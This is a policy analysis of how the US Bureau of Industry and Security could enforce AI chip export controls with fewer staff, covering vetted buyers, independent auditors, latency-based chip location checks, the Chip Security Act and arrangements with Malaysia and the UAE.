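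An operator that applies on time but gets no reply has to cut off a customer or risk losing access to American chips. BIS could prevent this by letting operators keep serving their customers while their applications are pending. It could also use the deadline to learn how many such data centers exist, since every operator that wants to keep its Chinese customers has to apply.

The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline. Even if BIS agrees that the limit is too low, it may not raise the limit in time for existing operators.

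### Arguments over the rule

The government argues that renting computing power defeats the purpose of the chip controls. BIS already restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so it calls the new control a logical extension. In its view, computing power on this scale can train or run models that support cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation. A company in Shenzhen can rent 10,000 chips in Johor without smuggling them and get much the same use from them as if they were in its own building.

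Morrison Foerster says the industry should consider commenting on the limit and on the method of adding up linked sites. It also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators have good grounds to complain about those statements, since BIS had told them for more than a decade that renting out computing power was outside its rules.

The low limit is easier to defend. A customer with 760 H100s cannot train a leading model quickly, but it can adapt an existing one or run it for many users, and BIS wants to restrict those uses too. A higher limit would give operators fewer customers to investigate, but it would let a Chinese company get more computing power from each unconnected site.

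A stronger objection is that rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes, while BIS is unlikely to recover a server smuggled to Shenzhen. If Chinese companies can't rent, some will pay smugglers or buy Chinese chips instead, and the United States will lose the revenue and the chance to see who is using the computing power. This argument depends on operators knowing their customers and sharing what they know, which most had no duty to do before November 2026.

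The threat of future export restrictions is serious for large data center companies, which need new chips every year or two, but much less so for a company that built one site for one Chinese customer and already has all the chips it wants.

Much also depends on how BIS decides the applications, which it has promised to review case by case. If it approves most of them with conditions, operators have a reason to apply, and BIS gets a register of large Chinese customers abroad. If it refuses nearly all of them, an operator with a valuable Chinese customer gains more by accepting a reseller's word than by asking who is behind the reseller.

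## Ways to enforce controls with fewer officials

The November 2026 rule on remote access already leaves most of the checking to data center operators and chip sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also save labor by, for example, vetting a buyer once instead of reviewing every order, or having chips report their location. All of these methods create some new work, such as approving buyers and following up when a chip stops reporting. Some also rely on people who lose money if they do the work well.

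### Buyers vetted once

BIS started the validated end user program in 2007 for civilian companies in China and soon extended it to India. It approved the first five companies in China that October. A chip plant buys machines, spare parts and chemicals all year, so one thorough review of the plant can replace hundreds of license applications.

In September 2008, GAO found that BIS had no agreement with Beijing to inspect these companies. An earlier understanding between the two governments covered only goods shipped under individual licenses, which validated end users did not need. GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an agreement, and the governments reached one in early 2009. For more than a year, BIS had let many of the companies' orders ship without review and without any assurance that it could see what they did with the goods.

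Vetting also goes out of date. The chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies, but Commerce put it on the Entity List in December 2020.

Annual licenses can reduce the number of applications officials must review. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to bring American equipment into their plants in China. BIS revoked that permission in September 2025. It called the permission a loophole, and says that licenses now control the capacity and technology level of Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants. BIS expected the change for the Korean-owned plants to add about 1,000 applications a year, equal to 3% of those it processed in 2025. It then issued annual licenses for 2026 to Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC. These probably avoided most of the extra work. Officials still review each company once a year and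 can refuse to let a plant expand.

The data center version of the Validated End User program restricts transfers more tightly than the older version, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Companies in the older program can receive goods through transfers within their own country, while an approved data center company can move chips only between its own approved sites. An inspector can therefore start with a list of those sites.

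The program probably saves officials less work on data centers than on chip plants, because data centers place fewer and larger orders, as the H200 approvals show. An operator that orders chips four times a year files only four applications, and officials can use each one to ask who the operator's customers are. The operator benefits mainly by not having to wait months for each license.

### Sellers, factories and laboratories

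In May 2025, BIS gave chip sellers a checklist of 11 red flags and seven steps for investigating buyers, according to Kharon, a company that sells data for such investigations. Under the checklist, sellers should find out who owns the buyer, whether the delivery address is a home, and whether the data center could run the chips. They can do this before shipping, when BIS itself makes very few visits. But checking may lose them the sale, and BIS needs its own investigators to catch sellers that don't check.

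The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relies on the seller's word in its rule on H200-class chips. BIS says an applicant that has not yet provided the certification can still qualify for case-by-case review by committing to submit it before export. Officials could therefore approve a sale before anyone has tested the chips.

Companies that run chip factories are easier to supervise than chip sellers, because there are few of these companies and they can see the designs of the chips they make. They can still fail to notice when a customer hides who the chips are for. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

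BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or the chip has too few transistors. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers in countries where AI chips need a license. Such a presumption saves officials a lot of work because companies have to show that a chip is not controlled.

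Independent laboratories also have a conflict of interest, though a milder one than sellers have. The exporter pays for the tests of H200-class chips, so a laboratory that fails a batch may lose the exporter's next order.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which auditors were paid from a common fund, worked at randomly assigned factories, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

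BIS could adopt the same arrangement for chip laboratories. Exporters would pay into the fund, and BIS would need only a few people to assign the laboratories and arrange repeat tests. The benefit would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, because anyone can buy an H200 and check its specifications. The benefit could be larger if BIS used private auditors to count servers abroad, because an outsider can't easily repeat that work.

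### Measuring where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly:

1. A trusted server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the round trip took.

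Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at a distance *d* of no more than

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

If the answer takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. The operator can't speed up the answer, and delaying it only makes the chip look farther away. Relaying the messages through a computer in Johor would not help, because that computer would have to wait for the chip in Shenzhen to sign the number.

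A cautious official would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, since radio links are faster than fiber. On that assumption, the 5-millisecond answer puts the chip within 750 km, and an answer from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. The test can still clearly distinguish Malaysia from China.

The method is less precise than these numbers suggest, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, but if its response takes 8 milliseconds to reach a server there, the timing only shows that the chip is within 800 km, assuming signals travel at fiber speed. That is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is outside China, but it might not be enough for a chip in Hanoi, which is about 135 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server in Hanoi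 would need a response within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

The check fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it on a computer in Malaysia, or if someone tampers with the trusted server. It also does not identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Johor passes even if a company in Shenzhen is renting it.

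Missing answers would create the most work. If a million exported chips had to answer once a month and 1% failed to for innocent reasons such as repairs or network faults, 10,000 answers would be missing each month. That is more than five times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in all of fiscal 2025. The manufacturer could resolve most of the missing answers by trying again a week later. Someone would still have to visit data centers that keep their chips off the internet for security.

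### Trials and Nvidia's position

There is little public evidence of how well location checks work at scale. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet's system is encouraging because it covers many data centers, but it is weaker evidence that the checks would stop smuggling, because Alphabet wants to find its chips and a smuggler would try to defeat the check.

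Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It could show which country a customer's chips are in, but Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Installing it is optional, so a smuggler could choose not to.

Nvidia has publicly opposed "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put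 this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. Independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contain much of the necessary technology, which makes Foster's account more believable. Nvidia may still doubt that tracking would work reliably for every customer, even if it can build it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location checks could make chips easier to attack. Any new software adds some risk, and a database of the world's AI chip locations would be an attractive target for spies. But a chip can sign a random number without letting anyone control it, so the risk depends largely on what else the manufacturer includes.

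### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check, but it had not become law by the start of December 2026. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Super Micro indictment a week before the vote had made the issue more urgent.

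Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include the act. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that members want in the final version.

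Even if the act passes, it may not lead to signal-delay checks. The text that the House committee approved, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent abroad. But Commerce can choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and, according to Newsroom America, company attestations. Attestations would give BIS another statement that it can't easily check, and audits would require someone to travel to the data centers. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them.

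Earlier drafts were more specific. A version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that permits location verification. A June 2026 amendment by the bill's House sponsor (Huizenga, 2026) would have started with an assessment of possible mechanisms. Assessing first makes sense given how little public evidence there is, but it also gives opponents more time to weaken the requirement.

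Foster originally wanted chips not to start unless they were properly licensed, but the act does not require that. A fact sheet from supporters of the act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, says that the act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the act does not require them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that did prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process. Buyers abroad will care whether kill switches are forbidden or merely not required, since few would want a data center that a foreign government could switch off.

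### Searching records with software

Software could do much of the searching that BIS's specialists did by hand in the inspector general's audit. A matching program could link each license to customs declarations, corporate registers and the other companies at the buyer's address. In the earlier Kuala Lumpur example, the program might find that a three-month-old firm with no other business had ordered $30 million worth of servers.

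Such a program would produce many false alarms, because most shipments are legal. Suppose smugglers divert 100 of 100,000 shipments, and the program flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest:

| | Shipments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 100 | 90 |
| Legal | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only about 4% of the flagged shipments are diverted. Still, checking all 2,088 of them would find 90 diverted shipments, while the same number of random checks would find about two. But officials would have to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because automatically refusing every flagged sale would block 22 legal sales for each diverted one.

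The program would also miss schemes that leave no trace in the records it searches, such as an unrecorded shipment from an Asian factory or a hidden owner.

AI models could help review license applications by reading leases, company filings and technical plans in many languages, and by drafting questions for the applicant. This help would be valuable at an agency that has at times had almost no one who could read Chinese. But a model can confuse two companies with similar names, so an officer should check the original record before relying on the model's output. Applicants can also use the same models to write convincing plans for data centers that don't exist.

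There appear to be no public measurements of how well AI-assisted license review works. BIS's figure for its automated screening tool is only a count of the applications screened. BIS could use records it already has to run a better test, mixing old applications that later led to diversion with ordinary ones and comparing the tool's warnings with those of experienced officers.

### Help from other governments

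Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, and companies must notify the authorities 30 days in advance. Malaysian customs officers can therefore use local law to stop servers leaving for Hong Kong without a permit, but they still have to find them. The permit requirement does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in Johor. BIS evidently did not think the permit was enough, because it added its own license requirement for Malaysia in November 2026.

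Singapore bases its control list on international agreements, which don't include the American limits on AI chips. Its government has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Its prosecutors have therefore relied on fraud law.

The United States has made broader agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, Commerce authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security says both countries' agreements have strong security conditions, but its annual report does not list them.

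In July 2026 BIS went further and let some buyers in the Emirates receive AI chips without a license. Some press reports suggested that this applied to the whole country, as National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes. The actual list, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), is much shorter:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
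- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends the approval.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a license. A company can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications, are not mentioned as part of this process.

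BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers other goods, to save about 50 applications a year, less than 0.2% of its caseload. But a single AI chip application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and the rule sets no limit on how many the listed companies can receive. Its list has a column for addresses, but the entries for G42 and Core42 are blank, so an export control officer in Dubai would need another source to find out which buildings to visit. BIS can still require a license if it learns of a prohibited use or user, and it may receive more information under the agreement with the Emirates than it has published.

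The agreement also serves commercial goals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked the approvals to Emirati promises to invest in American data centers. In the same rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify. The promise makes it harder for a licensing officer to recommend refusing an application, though it doesn't prove that politics will decide the outcome.

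### Bans, permissions and detailed rules

BIS could also save labor by writing rules that depend on fewer facts. For the order of 100 servers for Malaysia, the main options compare as follows:

| Rule | Facts that officials need | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI chips for Malaysia | 2: the product and the destination | All legitimate sales there |
| Free sales outside embargoed countries | 2: the product and the destination | Control over Chinese owners and remote customers |
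| Free sales to named buyers | 3: the product, the destination and the buyer's name | Easy sales to other buyers, and review of each order |
| November 2026 rule | 9: the product, the destination, the headquarters and parent of the buyer, the same for its customers, their computing power and use, and links between sites | Speed, and confidence that all the facts are right |

The counts are approximate, since one could divide the facts differently, but the chance of an error grows with the number of facts. If officials get each fact right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will get both of two facts right 90% of the time and all of nine facts right 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). In practice, many errors would not change the decision. An official who is wrong about the link between two data centers may still be right that the Chinese customers are far below the limit.

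Under a ban, officials can also decide once whether a server may go to Malaysia, but under the November 2026 rule they may have to keep reviewing that decision for as long as the chips are in use.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS currently has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and broad permission, which allows smuggling. It says location checks would let BIS approve more exports safely. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep chips out of China. A free-sale rule with location checks would need only one more fact than the version in the table, the chip's location, which could be obtained from the chip. But the government now also wants to restrict what Chinese companies can rent abroad, and for that it needs to know who the customers are.

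A simple rule can also create a lot of work for officials. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, including a worldwide license requirement without country tiers. Under such a rule, an exporter could tell at once that it needed a license, but officials would have to review every order, including those from Germany and Japan.
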